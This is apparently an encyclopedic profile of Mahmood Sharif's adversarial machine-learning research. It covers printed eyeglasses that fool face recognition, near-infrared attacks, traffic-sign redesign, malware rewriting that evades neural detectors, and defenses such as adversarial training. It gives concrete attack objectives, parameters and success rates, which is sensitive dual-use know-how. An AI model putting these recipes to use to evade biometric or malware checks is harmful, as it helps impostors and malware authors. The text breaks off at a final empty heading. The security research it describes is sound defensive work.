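# Mahmood Sharif on physical adversarial attacks and the security of machine learning

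## Who Sharif is and how he defines an attack on machine learning

Mahmood Sharif is a computer security researcher at Tel Aviv University. He works mainly on adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can deliberately make machine-learning systems fail and how to prevent this. A machine-learning system learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on an input built to fool it. Sharif and his co-authors have built such inputs against face recognition, malware detection, text search and chat models, and have also proposed defenses.

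Sharif earned his bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at the University of Haifa. He then did a PhD in electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University under Lujo Bauer and Nicolas Christin, finishing in December 2019. According to his homepage, he spent about the next two years in research groups at VMware and NortonLifeLock. He was a postdoctoral researcher at VMware and a principal research engineer at NortonLifeLock, according to Bar-Ilan University's *Mahmood Sharif Guest Lecture From TAU* (2022). He became a senior lecturer at Tel Aviv University in October 2021 and an associate professor in July 2025, according to the university's *Prof. Mahmood Sharif*; older pages, including his homepage, still list him as a senior lecturer. He leads the university's PLUS Group (Privacy, Learning, Usability, and Security), which also studies how people behave around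 security and privacy.

### Finding an input that fools a model

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each possible class. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the model get it wrong. In his dissertation, *Practical Inference-Time Attacks Against Machine-Learning Systems and a Defense Against Them*, Sharif (2019) illustrates this with a photograph of a lion. A neural network classifies the photograph as a lion with probability 0.99. After changes that are close to zero at every pixel, the same network classifies it as a pelican with probability 0.97.

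The basic recipe for finding such changes comes from Christian Szegedy and colleagues. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, the 2016 paper on eyeglasses that fool face recognition, restate it as an optimization problem. Let x be the image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the model's list of probabilities. Let h be the list the attacker would like to see: 1 for the target class and 0 for all others. The attacker looks for the change r that makes

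|f(x + r) − h| + κ|r|

as small as possible, while keeping every value of x + r between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks as the model moves its probability onto the target class. The second term shrinks as the change itself gets smaller, and the constant κ sets how much of one the attacker will trade for the other.

The usual way to solve this is gradient descent, which developers also use to train neural networks. In training, a developer calculates how a slight change to each of the model's internal weights would affect its error, moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels in the same way. In a common variant, projected gradient descent, the attacker sets a limit on the size of r and brings the image back within that limit after every step. Sharif gives 20 to 100 steps as typical. One explanation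 in the literature for why tiny changes are enough is that each unit in a network responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, so many slight changes that push the same way can add up to a large change in the output.

All of this requires the gradient, and computing it directly requires access to the model's internals. Security researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker in the eyeglasses paper can change the inputs to a trained model but not its training data, which makes this an evasion attack. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can use them to compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs to work out which changes help. A black-box attacker can also build an adversarial example against their own model and hope that it fools the target,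 which it often does. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example", complains in his lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that papers use "black box" for quite different amounts of access and says they should specify which they mean.

In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, a paper on attacking text search, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) defend giving the attacker white-box access, which can seem like an unfair advantage. They argue that many real services run models whose weights anyone can download, and that weights can leak. They also want to know how badly a system can fail in the worst case, which a weak attack would hide.

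### What machine learning adds to a system's risks

A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can try to make it fail. In the eyeglasses paper, Sharif and colleagues write that adding machine learning to a system, whatever its benefits, "increases the attack surface". They conclude that people should advocate integrating only algorithms that are robust against evasion.

This rule is strict, because the same discussion describes the defenses of the time as ineffective, or as tested only on simple tasks such as reading handwritten digits or on networks that were behind the state of the art. Taken literally, the rule would have kept deep neural networks out of face recognition in 2016. It is easier to accept if it applies only to systems that somebody has a motive to cheat. The paper's closing words suggest this narrower reading, since Sharif and his coauthors hope to inform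 deliberation about how far to trust machine learning "in adversarial settings".

Sharif states most clearly in his dissertation which attacks he considers worth studying. In most earlier work, researchers looked for the smallest change to the pixels that would cause an error and assumed the attacker had complete control over the input. Sharif writes that such attacks have "limited practical implications" from a security point of view. A person in front of a camera can change their appearance but can't set the value of a particular pixel. His own attacks therefore have to meet several objectives at once. Adversarial eyeglasses must use colors that an ordinary printer can produce and must keep working as the wearer's pose changes, and an altered piece of malware must still run. He presented his work in the same terms in a talk, Technion's *The Security of Machine Learning in the Real World*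 (2020). The abstracts for that talk and for his 2022 lecture at Bar-Ilan University don't mention AI alignment, catastrophic risk or regulation, and neither does his speaker biography, RSA Conference's *Mahmood Sharif*.

Publishing work of this kind gives attackers a method and, in the case of the search paper, the code. In that paper's ethics section, Ben-Tov and Sharif concede that their attack is practical, that they demonstrated it on widely used models, and that people could misuse it. They give three reasons for publishing anyway. Operators and users who know about the weakness can decide where to use such search systems and which text sources to trust. Researchers can use the attack to measure robustness and test defenses. Open code also lets others study why the models are vulnerable.

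These are the standard arguments for disclosure in computer security, and the paper doesn't try to weigh the benefit against the harm in numbers. It also reports that adapted versions of the attack get past common defenses. A defender who tested only against older attacks would have felt safer than they were, so the warning was useful, but operators received it without a ready repair.

### The dispute over Lp-norms

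Researchers who want a "small" change usually measure it with an Lp-norm, a formula that reduces all the pixel changes to one number. For a change r with d entries,

‖r‖ₚ = (|r₁|ᵖ + |r₂|ᵖ + … + |r_d|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance, the L2-norm. As p grows without limit, it becomes L∞, the largest change to any single pixel. L0, which is included in the family by convention, counts how many pixels changed. In a 28-by-28 grayscale image, which has 784 pixels, changing one pixel by 0.9 gives an L0 of 1, an L2 of 0.9 and an L∞ of 0.9. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L0 of 784, an L2 of 2.8 and an L∞ of 0.1. The single-pixel change is therefore smaller under L0 and L2 but larger under L∞.

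Attackers in the research literature keep one of these numbers under a threshold and assume that a person would then notice nothing. Defenders rely on the same assumption. In adversarial training, developers generate altered images within the threshold and train the model to give each one its original label. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) concluded that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

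Two images can look alike to a person even when the norm of the difference between them is large. If a picture of a dog is shifted a pixel or two to the side, a person sees the same dog. But the norm compares values position by position, so wherever the picture has an edge or a texture, the old and new values no longer match. Sharif and colleagues use two examples from Logan Engstrom and colleagues, who shifted and rotated 32-by-32 photographs until a network misclassified a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 color values differ from the original, the L2 distance is at least 15.83, and the largest single change (L∞) is at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. In their own experiments, Sharif and colleagues used limits of 6 for L2 and 0.1 for L∞. An attacker who searches only within such limits will miss these images, and a model trained to resist changes within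 them may still misclassify the images.

To show that a small norm is not sufficient for two images to look alike, Sharif and his coauthors recruited 399 people in the United States through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and ran a separate study for each norm. Each participant labeled 25 images, choosing from ten categories. One group saw unaltered images, another saw versions altered to fool a neural network but not people, and a third saw versions altered to a similar degree but with the aim of fooling both. If the groups disagreed about what a picture showed, its versions did not look alike. Participants labeled the images rather than rating their similarity because pictures can resemble each other in many ways, which would have made a question about similarity vague.

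The team used 75 handwritten digits for L0, and one member manually edited them in a photo editor to make the versions meant to fool people. It used 100 small photographs of animals and vehicles for L2 and L∞. An algorithm produced both kinds of altered image from these photographs by raising or lowering their structural similarity (SSIM) to the original, a score meant to track how people judge image quality.

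| Norm | Participants | Size of change | Correct labels, unaltered images | Correct labels, altered to fool the network only | Correct labels, altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (digits) | 201 | about 4.5 to 4.9% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 (photographs) | 99 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ (photographs) | 99 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digits provide the most convincing evidence. Changing about one pixel in twenty, an amount comparable to earlier attacks, made one digit look like another, and participants were confident in their wrong answers (4.19 on a five-point scale). If an altered 3 now looks like an 8 to everyone, adversarial training that keeps the label 3 trains the model to classify the image differently from people.

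The L∞ result is less conclusive. Even the images that were supposed to look unchanged lowered accuracy from 91% to 79%, so a limit of 0.1 already permits visible damage. A year later, in his dissertation, Sharif treated 8/255, or about 0.03, as the typical limit for the same collection of photographs, but the study did not test people at that level. Sharif and colleagues concede that a lower threshold might make a small norm sufficient, though attacks might then stop working too. They chose the L2 limit of 6 themselves because they found no accepted bound in the literature. They say the adversarial examples in earlier papers may well have been imperceptible, but that the norm and threshold alone do not guarantee it.

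They had no replacement to offer either. SSIM scores the rotated horse's similarity to the original at only 0.36 out of 1, although the two images look much the same. It gives 0.95 to a pair of portraits in which the faces of Judi Dench and Daniel Craig were swapped, but only 0.87 to a portrait and a noisy copy of itself. They advised researchers to keep using such measures but also to test on people.

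In June 2018, Goodfellow argued for norms on the grounds that they are easy to compute and analyze. He was making a general case, not answering Sharif's paper. To score a model on altered images, a researcher needs the correct label for each one, and paying people to label them all is slow and expensive. If the change stays within a suitable norm limit, the researcher can reuse the original image's label. Goodfellow called this a toy game for basic research. He said that defenders found it extremely hard to win despite its simplicity, and that it does not model real attacks. He also didn't think the aim should be to match human perception.

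That answers half of the 2018 paper, since someone playing a toy game can ignore shifted photographs. But giving an altered image the original's label works only if the true class stays the same inside the limit, and the altered digits show that it may not. Goodfellow gave a similar warning about L2 in his slides, pointing out that a handwritten 4 and a handwritten 9 can be 2.83 apart, while a 4 and a noisy copy of it are 4.8 apart. He preferred L∞ for images, partly because it stops an attacker from concentrating the whole change on a few pixels and so erasing or redrawing a stroke.

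A month later, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Goodfellow, raised a different objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They too noted that shifting an image by one pixel is subtle to a person but large in any Lp-norm. Sharif and his co-authors wanted a better measure of similarity, but Gilmer's group doubted that similarity to an original image matters to real attackers. They looked for a product or service where an attacker's altered input would have to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture because viewers will tolerate it, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

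Gilmer and colleagues applied the same test to the eyeglasses. They argue that an impostor at a guarded checkpoint would prefer a good prosthetic disguise that also fools the guard. This is a fair point about that scenario, but it has less force when a person only wants to avoid recognition and the guards don't know whose face to look for, a case that Gilmer's group itself finds plausible. The attacker then only has to avoid looking suspicious, which is close to the requirement Sharif's team had set for its glasses.

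Researchers have nonetheless continued to study norm-based attacks. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026), Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat studied attacks limited by the L1-norm, the sum of the absolute changes to pixel values. They accept that closeness in an Lp-norm is not the same as looking alike, so they add a second limit on how far any single pixel value may move. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success under the extra limit, while the median largest change fell by 80%. The same L1 limit therefore allows either a few glaring changes or a faint change spread over many pixels, and the attacks work nearly as well either way. To check appearance, they used two learned measures of image distance, but they caution that a better score on these does not establish that a person would see no difference.

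## Printed eyeglasses that fool face recognition

In their 2016 eyeglasses paper, Sharif and colleagues first measured how much it matters that an attacker in front of a camera can't set individual pixels. They simulated an attacker who can edit any pixel on the face, and tested the attack on a 39-layer network that recognizes 2,622 celebrities. The attacker tried either dodging, in which the network misidentifies the attacker as anyone else, or impersonation, in which it misidentifies the attacker as one chosen person. Every attempt succeeded, and the average face pixel changed by only 1.7, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The team then found that printing and scanning such changes introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than 13 times the size of the change.

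Imperceptible changes to an image can sometimes survive printing. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues note in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), the sequel to the eyeglasses paper, that Kurakin and colleagues fooled networks with photographs of printed images altered in this way. But those changes covered the whole image, and an attacker can't print over everything a camera sees.

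### How the pattern is computed

To address this, the team made a visible change where people expect to see one. The attacker wears glasses with patterned frames, which cover about 6.5% of the image, and leaves the rest of the face unchanged. In digital simulations, Sharif and colleagues succeeded in every attempt, except that impersonations against the 2,622-person network succeeded about 92% of the time.

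An algorithm starts with frames in one solid color, places them on photographs of the attacker and adjusts their colors by gradient descent. To impersonate person t, it looks for the pattern r that minimizes

Σ softmaxloss(f(x + r), t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

where the sum runs over a set of photographs x of the attacker, and f(x + r) is the network's output for a photograph with the frames added. If f_t is the output for person t,

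softmaxloss(f, t) = −log(exp(f_t) / Σᵢ exp(f_i))

This value is low when the network scores t above everyone else. For dodging, the attacker replaces t with their own identity and reverses the sign, so the algorithm pushes the network's output away from the right answer. The algorithm sums over many photographs because no two pictures of a face are identical, and a pattern tuned to one may fail on another. For the same reason, it randomly moves the frames by up to three pixels and rotates them by up to four degrees in each step.

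The second term, total variation, penalizes abrupt changes of color:

TV(r) = Σ √((r_{i,j} − r_{i+1,j})² + (r_{i,j} − r_{i,j+1})²)

Total variation measures how much each pixel differs from the next one in each direction. Solid-colored frames score zero and speckled ones score high. Low scores are better because a camera is unlikely to capture extreme differences between neighboring pixels accurately, and because smooth patches look more natural.

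The third term is the non-printability score. For a pixel of color q and a set P of colors that the printer can produce, it is the product of the distances from q to every color in P:

NPS(q) = Π |q − p|, for all p in P

One small factor makes the whole product small, so a pixel scores well if it is close to any printable color. The pattern's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. To find P, the team printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the more than 10,000 resulting colors to 30. Printers also reproduce colors within their range inaccurately, so the team recorded the color printed for each color requested, then requested the one whose printed result was closest to the color it wanted.

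They set κ₁ to 0.15 and κ₂ to 0.25 without exploring many alternatives, because a run of 300 steps took over four hours on a laptop.

### What happened when people wore the frames

Sharif, Bhagavatula and Bauer wore the glasses themselves. They trained one network to recognize ten people and another to recognize 143, including themselves in both groups. They printed the frames on glossy photo paper for about $0.22 a pair and stuck them to real glasses. Each wearer stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and changed pose only slightly. The percentages below are shares of the 30 to 50 images taken in each session.

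| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation | Impersonation with a confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | Bhagavatula | 97% | Sharif | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | Sharif (larger frames) | 80% | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
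| 143 people | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

With the standard frames, Sharif could not dodge the ten-person network in any image. The team guessed that the network associated glasses with him because he was the only one of the ten who wore them in the training photographs. Frames covering 10% of the image worked, but they were easier to notice.

The last column matters for real systems because their operators can reject any match below a chosen confidence. For the ten-person network, a threshold of 0.85 eliminated false matches among ordinary photographs and still accepted 92% of correct ones. With that threshold, two of the six impersonations failed completely. Without it, those two worked about one time in six, which might be enough to get past a system that allows unlimited tries but would be little use against one that locks people out after failed attempts.

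These attacks assume white-box access. The team also attacked Face++, a commercial recognition service that returned only the three most likely names and a confidence score for each. The team trained the service on the same ten people. Randomly colored glasses were enough for dodging in several images, so they concentrated on impersonation. They used particle swarm optimization, which starts with a group of random patterns (here 25) and repeatedly moves each one toward the best patterns that it and the group have found so far. If the target was not among the three names, the search first moved toward someone who was, and from there toward the target. All four impersonations succeeded in each of three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries, depending on the attacker and target. The team ran this test only on digital images and did not print the frames.

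### Learning from real eyeglass designs

Smoothness and printability can be written as formulas, but nobody has a formula for looking like ordinary glasses. Sharif's team tried symmetric patterns and gradual color shifts, with limited success. In an article first dated April 2018 and published in 2019, Sharif and colleagues used example images instead. They collected 26,520 images through web searches, kept the 8,340 that a classifier identified as glasses on a white background, and transferred the colors and textures to a single frame shape.

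Their method, adversarial generative nets, extends a common way of training networks to produce realistic images. A generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a picture of frames. A discriminator D learns to output 1 for real designs and 0 for generated ones, while the generator learns to fool it. The team added the face recognizer F, which stays fixed, and trained the generator to minimize

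Σ log(1 − D(G(z))) − κ Σ Loss_F(x + G(z))

The first sum falls as the discriminator accepts more of the frames as real. For impersonation, Loss_F is the probability the recognizer assigns to the target minus the total it assigns to everyone else. For dodging, it is the total for everyone except the wearer minus the probability for the wearer. The minus sign in front of κ means training the generator pushes Loss_F up. In practice, the team rescaled the two training signals and gave three quarters of the weight to fooling the recognizer.

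For the physical attacks, participants wore 3D-printed frames with green tracking dots, which let the program fit the pattern to different head positions. The team tested four networks, two built on the 2016 architecture and two on a smaller one called OpenFace. While preparing them, the team found that ordinary generated glasses, with no attack in the pattern, made the larger network of the 2016 type misidentify people 27% of the time. After the team retrained it on faces with added glasses, the rate fell to about 5%. The baseline photographs in 2016 showed the wearers without the frames, so some of the dodging success reported then may have come from wearing any glasses at all.

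Against the retrained networks, dodging worked in 97% of video frames, compared with 67% for the 2016 method. Average impersonation success rose from 31% to about 70%, but the new figure is too high for an attacker who needs to pass as one particular person. When an impersonation failed, often because the pattern had colors too extreme to print, Sharif and colleagues drew another target at random. They tried 22 targets to obtain 12 results, and in one of those only 3% of frames matched the target. With a confidence threshold, four of the 12 impersonations failed in every frame.

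Under more realistic lighting, which ranged from that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop, dodging with the new frames still worked 96% of the time and impersonation 61%. The team also tried an adaptive attack, which is redesigned with knowledge of the defense it faces. The defense was a separate network that had detected adversarial images without error in its own test. After the team trained the generator to fool this detector as well, every dodging attempt and at least 90% of impersonations still succeeded in digital tests. Attackers also don't each need custom glasses. In another digital test, ten designs computed from photographs of 100 people let more than 90% of the other people tested dodge recognition.

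To test whether the frames looked plausible, the team showed 301 people pictures of frames and asked which designs were real and which an algorithm had made. Participants marked 61% of the real designs as real, compared with 47% of those from the new method. Among patterns made for physical use, they marked 45% of the new method's designs as real, compared with 34% of the 2016 method's. These results support the claim that the new frames look more like real designs than the 2016 ones, but they are weaker evidence about what a guard would notice, since participants were looking for fakes and saw pictures of frames that nobody was wearing.

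The team also used the method to generate 600,000 handwritten digits, of which about 8% fooled a classifier that was 99.48% accurate on normal test images. An automatic filter then chose the 5,004 most likely to be readable, based on the discriminator and on the probability the fooled classifier still assigned to the intended digit. No human participants labeled these images. They have no original from which to measure an Lp-norm, so a defense that only resists small changes offers no guarantee against them.

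### Near-infrared cameras

Many login and access systems photograph faces in near-infrared light, just beyond what people can see, because it works in the dark. *Accessorize in the Dark* (Cohen and Sharif, 2023) tested whether such systems are harder to fool. This is plausible because near-infrared images vary less with the lighting and have one channel instead of three, which gives an attacker fewer values to change.

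Near-infrared face recognition systems usually compare a near-infrared image with a gallery of ordinary photographs. The two kinds of image differ considerably, and *The Invisible Threat* (2025), a study of attacks on these systems, calls this problem the "modality gap". A network converts every image into a list of numbers, and the system picks the gallery photograph whose list is most similar. For dodging, Cohen and Sharif lowered the similarity to the wearer's own photograph and raised the similarity to the closest other person. For impersonation, they also penalized every gallery member whose similarity came within 0.2 of the target's, which leaves a margin for any similarity lost in printing.

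They had to redefine printability too. Photographing a printed grayscale palette with a near-infrared camera showed that only values from about 40 to 180, out of 255, could be reproduced. The new score adds up how far each pixel v falls outside that range:

NPS = Σ [max(0, 40 − v) + max(0, v − 180)]

Three people wore the printed frames in one dark room to test them against six models, with ten photographs per attempt. Dodging worked in 98% of photographs on average and in at least 93% for every model. (The abstract gives a minimum of 96.66%, which doesn't match the paper's results table.) Impersonation worked in 78% of photographs on average. The supposed advantage of near-infrared did not protect these models, at least under these conditions.

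One of the six models had been adversarially trained with rectangular patches, which made impersonation harder but did almost nothing to prevent dodging. Dodging still succeeded 97% of the time. Impersonation fell to 37%, but that is an average over only three wearers, who succeeded in ten, one and none of their ten photographs. The larger digital test is a better guide. In it, impersonation succeeded 53% of the time against the defended model and at least 89% of the time against the others.

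The attack also worked better when the attacker knew the model. When Cohen and Sharif tested physical dodging glasses on a model related to the one they were designed for, the success rate dropped to between 23% and 63%. When the two models had different architectures, it was 13% or less, except that glasses designed for the one model outside the related group worked 33% of the time against the adversarially trained model.

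Later researchers have found less visible ways to attack near-infrared systems. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) replaces the glasses with patches of transparent ink that absorbs infrared light, forming a pattern that the camera records but bystanders can't see. This removes much of the problem of looking suspicious, which took so much effort to address with the glasses. The attack's average success rate was 82%, compared with 64% for earlier methods.

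In *Red Bleed*, Hu, Wang and Chang attacked three commercial face-recognition modules for Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system. Microsoft confirmed the flaw and released a patch in April 2025. This was a presentation attack, the general term for putting something fake in front of a biometric sensor, so it does not show that adversarial eyeglasses would have worked on the same modules. The results for ordinary cameras are harder to apply to current systems because they come from networks of the mid-2010s. The near-infrared studies do not show how well the same glasses would work against a visible-light system sold in 2026.

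### Redesigning traffic signs

A defender usually has to accept the world as it is and change the model. But people design traffic signs, and they could design them so that models are harder to fool. Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, turned this into an optimization problem:

min over S and F of E[ max over δ of L(F(x + δ), y) ]

S is the official design of the signs, F is the model, x is an image of a sign made to that design, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change, and L is the model's error. The attacker picks the change that raises the error most, and the defender picks the design and model that keep the resulting error low on average. Ordinary adversarial training solves the same problem with the design fixed.

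The team kept the outer shape of each sign, since a triangle means a warning to drivers, and changed only the symbol inside and its color. For each of seven signs, it tried five alternative symbols found online, trained a model with each, and kept the symbol that gave the best accuracy under attack. It then adjusted the colors by gradient descent while continuing to train the model. Optimizing the colors mattered more than choosing the symbols, but random colors, or seven colors chosen to be far apart, did worse than changing the symbols alone.

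The attacker in the main physical scenario has white-box access to the model and places four square stickers on the image, covering about 5% of it. An adversarially trained ResNet (a standard image classifier) labeled 67.5% of attacked images correctly with the original signs and 83.9% with the redesigned ones. The accuracy of MobileNet, a smaller classifier, rose from 45.3% to 69.9%. Accuracy on images without stickers also rose slightly, whereas defenses usually lower it. A separate set of designs, made to resist small changes to every pixel, raised the ResNet's accuracy under that attack from 49% to 74%.

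People could still read the sticker-resistant signs. In a study with 108 participants, those who saw the new designs identified 93% correctly, compared with 94% for the originals. However, participants saw a legend first, and drivers seeing a new sign would not have one.

Shua and colleagues say the method is not ready for use on roads. They tested seven signs, while a standard German collection has 43 classes, and they did not train any single model to resist both kinds of attack. The images were synthetic and the stickers digital. The team argues that real stickers would work less well because of printing and camera errors. That argument is reasonable for the attacks they tried, but it gives no guarantee against a better attack.

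Yang (2024), in *RED*, also redesigned road signs, using a method meant to work against many kinds of patches without assuming a particular attacker. Yang found in physical and digital tests that the signs were much less vulnerable to patches than signs protected by existing techniques.

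## Malware detectors, and how to measure and improve robustness

Someone wearing adversarial eyeglasses only has to avoid looking suspicious, but an attacker who alters malware must keep the program running and doing the same harm, which is a stricter requirement. A program file is a long sequence of bytes, and changing even one at random can break it. But nobody looks at the bytes, so the attacker can change thousands of them without having to make the file look like the original.

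Antivirus products examine a program's file without running it (static analysis) and run the program to watch what it does (dynamic analysis). Some static detectors are neural networks that read a file's raw bytes and estimate the probability that it is malicious. In *Malware Makeover* (2019, final version 2021), Lucas, Sharif and colleagues attacked three such networks.

### Rewriting a program without changing its behavior

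The team adapted binary diversification, a technique defenders use to produce many versions of a program that behave identically but differ in their bytes, so that an exploit written for one version fails on another. The team's tools replace or reorder instructions, for example by subtracting −16 instead of adding 16. They also displace code, moving a piece of it elsewhere in the file and filling the gap with instructions that have no net effect.

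When the team made 200 random rewrites of each malicious program, at most four programs in 100 got past any one detector. The attacker therefore needs the detector's gradient to choose among rewrites, but ordinary gradient descent doesn't work on bytes because a byte can't be changed slightly, as a pixel can. It has 256 separate possible values, most of which would break the program. However, the three networks first convert each byte to a list of eight numbers, and an attacker can compute a gradient for those. The algorithm proposes a random rewrite that preserves the program's behavior, calculates how it would shift the numbers, and keeps it only if the shift points broadly in the direction that raises the detector's error. A black-box attacker instead queries the detector after each rewrite to decide whether to keep it.

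The team trained two of the detectors, AvastNet and MalConv, on 278,316 Windows programs. A program counted as malicious if more than 40 antivirus products had flagged it and as benign if none had. This rule excluded ambiguous programs, which probably made the task easier. At a threshold that flagged only 0.1% of benign programs, the two detectors caught 95% and 96% of malware. The third detector, Endgame, was already public.

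For each detector, the team selected 100 malicious programs and attacked each one ten times. When the white-box attacker could displace code and enlarge the file by up to 5%, every program evaded every detector at least once, except for one program that never evaded AvastNet. Swapping and reordering instructions was much less effective, and at most 52% of programs evaded detection in ten tries. The black-box attack, with three tries per program, succeeded for 95% of programs against MalConv, 92% against AvastNet and 59% against Endgame.

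Felix Kreuk and colleagues had already achieved similar white-box success by adding bytes that never run. A defender can counter this attack by blanking out every part of the file that contains no instructions before classifying it. The defense cut the success rate of Kreuk's attack to below 15% in most cases, but displaced code still evaded detection more than 90% of the time.

Lucas and colleagues also submitted rewritten malware to VirusTotal, a service that at the time ran files through 68 commercial antivirus products. The median number of products that flagged a program was 55 for the originals, 43 after random rewriting, and between 33 and 36 after guided rewriting. More than half of the drop came from rewriting alone, presumably because some products look for known byte patterns. Guidance accounts for the rest, even though the team had computed the rewrites against its own networks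 and Endgame, not the commercial products. Among 15 vendors that advertised machine learning, the median fell from 12 to between 7 and 9, and one well-known product missed 85% of the programs from one version of the attack. The rewrites should not affect dynamic analysis, since the program's behavior stays the same.

The team checked that claim by running ten rewritten benign programs, a stress-testing tool and ten pieces of malware, all of which behaved as before. They later found a bug that could occasionally have broken a program, but fixing it did not noticeably reduce the attack's success.

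The method is much less effective against detectors that don't read raw bytes. *Semantic-preserving Reinforcement Learning Attack Against Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection* (2020) tested it on networks that classify a graph of how control passes between blocks of code. The method succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the researchers concluded that such networks are hard to evade without changing the graph's structure.

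### Training detectors to resist rewritten malware

One possible defense is to convert every program to a standard form before classifying it, which undoes the attacker's choices. This cut the success rate of instruction changes against Endgame from 62% to 3%. The defense is less promising against displaced code, because an attacker can disguise the filler instructions so that a defender can't safely remove them.

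Another defense is to blank out a random quarter of the instruction bytes before classification. In the original tests, this lowered attack success from between 83% and 100% to between 0% and 20%, with little loss of accuracy. When the group tried it again two years later, it lowered the success rate of attacks that displace code only from 86% to 65%. It also cut the share of malware detected, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, from 96% to 56%, a loss few antivirus companies would accept.

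Lucas and colleagues therefore advised against relying on machine learning alone and recommended adding detection methods that don't use it. This is more practical than the eyeglasses paper's rule against using vulnerable models at all. Later work supports the caution. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), researchers applied code optimization, a similar clean-up step, to programs before three detectors classified them. Their newer attack, MalGuise, still succeeded more than 74% of the time. They also tested a rule that caught almost all altered malware but flagged over half of benign programs too.

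In 2021 the group dismissed adversarial training as too slow. Adversarial training is practical for images because a computer can alter one in a fraction of a second, but the instruction-changing attack took an average of 4,424 seconds per program. One pass through the training data would have required 220,000 altered programs, or about 31 years of computation. Lucas, Pai and colleagues made it feasible in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2023. They sped up the code, ran more than 140 processes on 13 servers, and stopped each attack after one to ten rounds instead of 200. A training run then took one to ten days.

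These weaker attacks were good enough for training. The full 200-round attack succeeded 9% of the time on average against a MalConv model trained on displaced code with up to ten rounds of rewriting, compared with 90% against the original model. Even one round of rewriting per training example lowered the figure to 30%. Training on random rewrites left attack success at 78%, compared with 13% for guided rewrites with the same limit of five rounds.

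The paper's abstract gives a reduction from 90% to 5%, which seems to compare an average with a best case. The group's later figures show a drop from 78% to 5% when the file could grow by 1%, and from 99% to 11% when it could grow by 5%.

A model trained on one attack can remain vulnerable to another, so the team also trained a model on all three: instruction changes, displaced code and Kreuk's appended bytes. This model was more robust overall but missed more unaltered malware. It correctly classified 49% of malware altered in ways it had not seen in training, such as renaming file sections, compared with 23% for the original model.

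A year later, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, by Lucas, Lin and colleagues, dropped the requirement that training examples be working programs. Training examples don't have to run as an attacker's malware does, because the detector never executes them. Their method, GreedyBlock, finds the parts of a file that most affect the detector's decision and overwrites them with misleading bytes. It also hides random parts of the input during training so that the detector can't depend on a few bytes. Only one example in each batch is altered, rather than half the batch, which helps preserve accuracy on ordinary programs.

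The table compares MalConv models. The ranges cover attacks that enlarge the file by 1%, 3% and 5%. The training times in the second and third rows are totals across many processes.

| Training | Success of instruction changes | Success of displaced code | Success of appended bytes | Ordinary malware detected | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26% | 78–99% | 65–95% | 96% | not given |
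| On displaced code | 13% | 5–11% | 36–71% | 93% | 117 days |
| On all three attacks | 13% | 10–21% | 9–33% | 91% | 173 days |
| GreedyBlock | 10% | 5–16% | 8–17% | 96% | 11 days |

An attacker can choose whichever method works best, so the highest attack success rate in each row matters most. That rate is 71% for the model trained only on displaced code, 33% for the one trained on all three attacks, and 17% for GreedyBlock. The fastest GreedyBlock runs took a little over a day, which fits the "hours" in the paper's title better than the 11 days the best model took.

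That model was also the most robust of 375 that the team trained with different settings and tested on the same 100 malicious programs. Selecting the model with the best score probably overstates its robustness slightly, since some of its lead may be luck. Testing all 375 took several months. To speed this up, Lucas and colleagues trained a simple predictor to estimate a model's robustness from quick measurements, such as how sharply its output changes with small changes in the input. The estimates correlated strongly with the measured results (0.90 or higher), and using the predictor to find the most robust model took about 20 to 50% of the usual computation.

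### Classifiers that vote

Adversarial training aims to make a single model give the right answer. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2019) instead proposed *n-ML*, in which the defender trains several classifiers to agree on ordinary inputs but disagree on adversarial ones. The classifiers vote, and the system rejects any input on which too few of them agree. If seven out of nine must agree, for example, an attacker has to make at least seven classifiers give the same wrong answer with one altered input.

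A voting defense requires running several models on each input, and it sometimes rejects harmless inputs. A stricter voting rule makes attacks harder but rejects more of them. An adaptive attacker would optimize the input against all the classifiers at once, so a low success rate for an attack on one classifier would be weak evidence that the vote is secure.

### Why stronger attacks give more accurate scores

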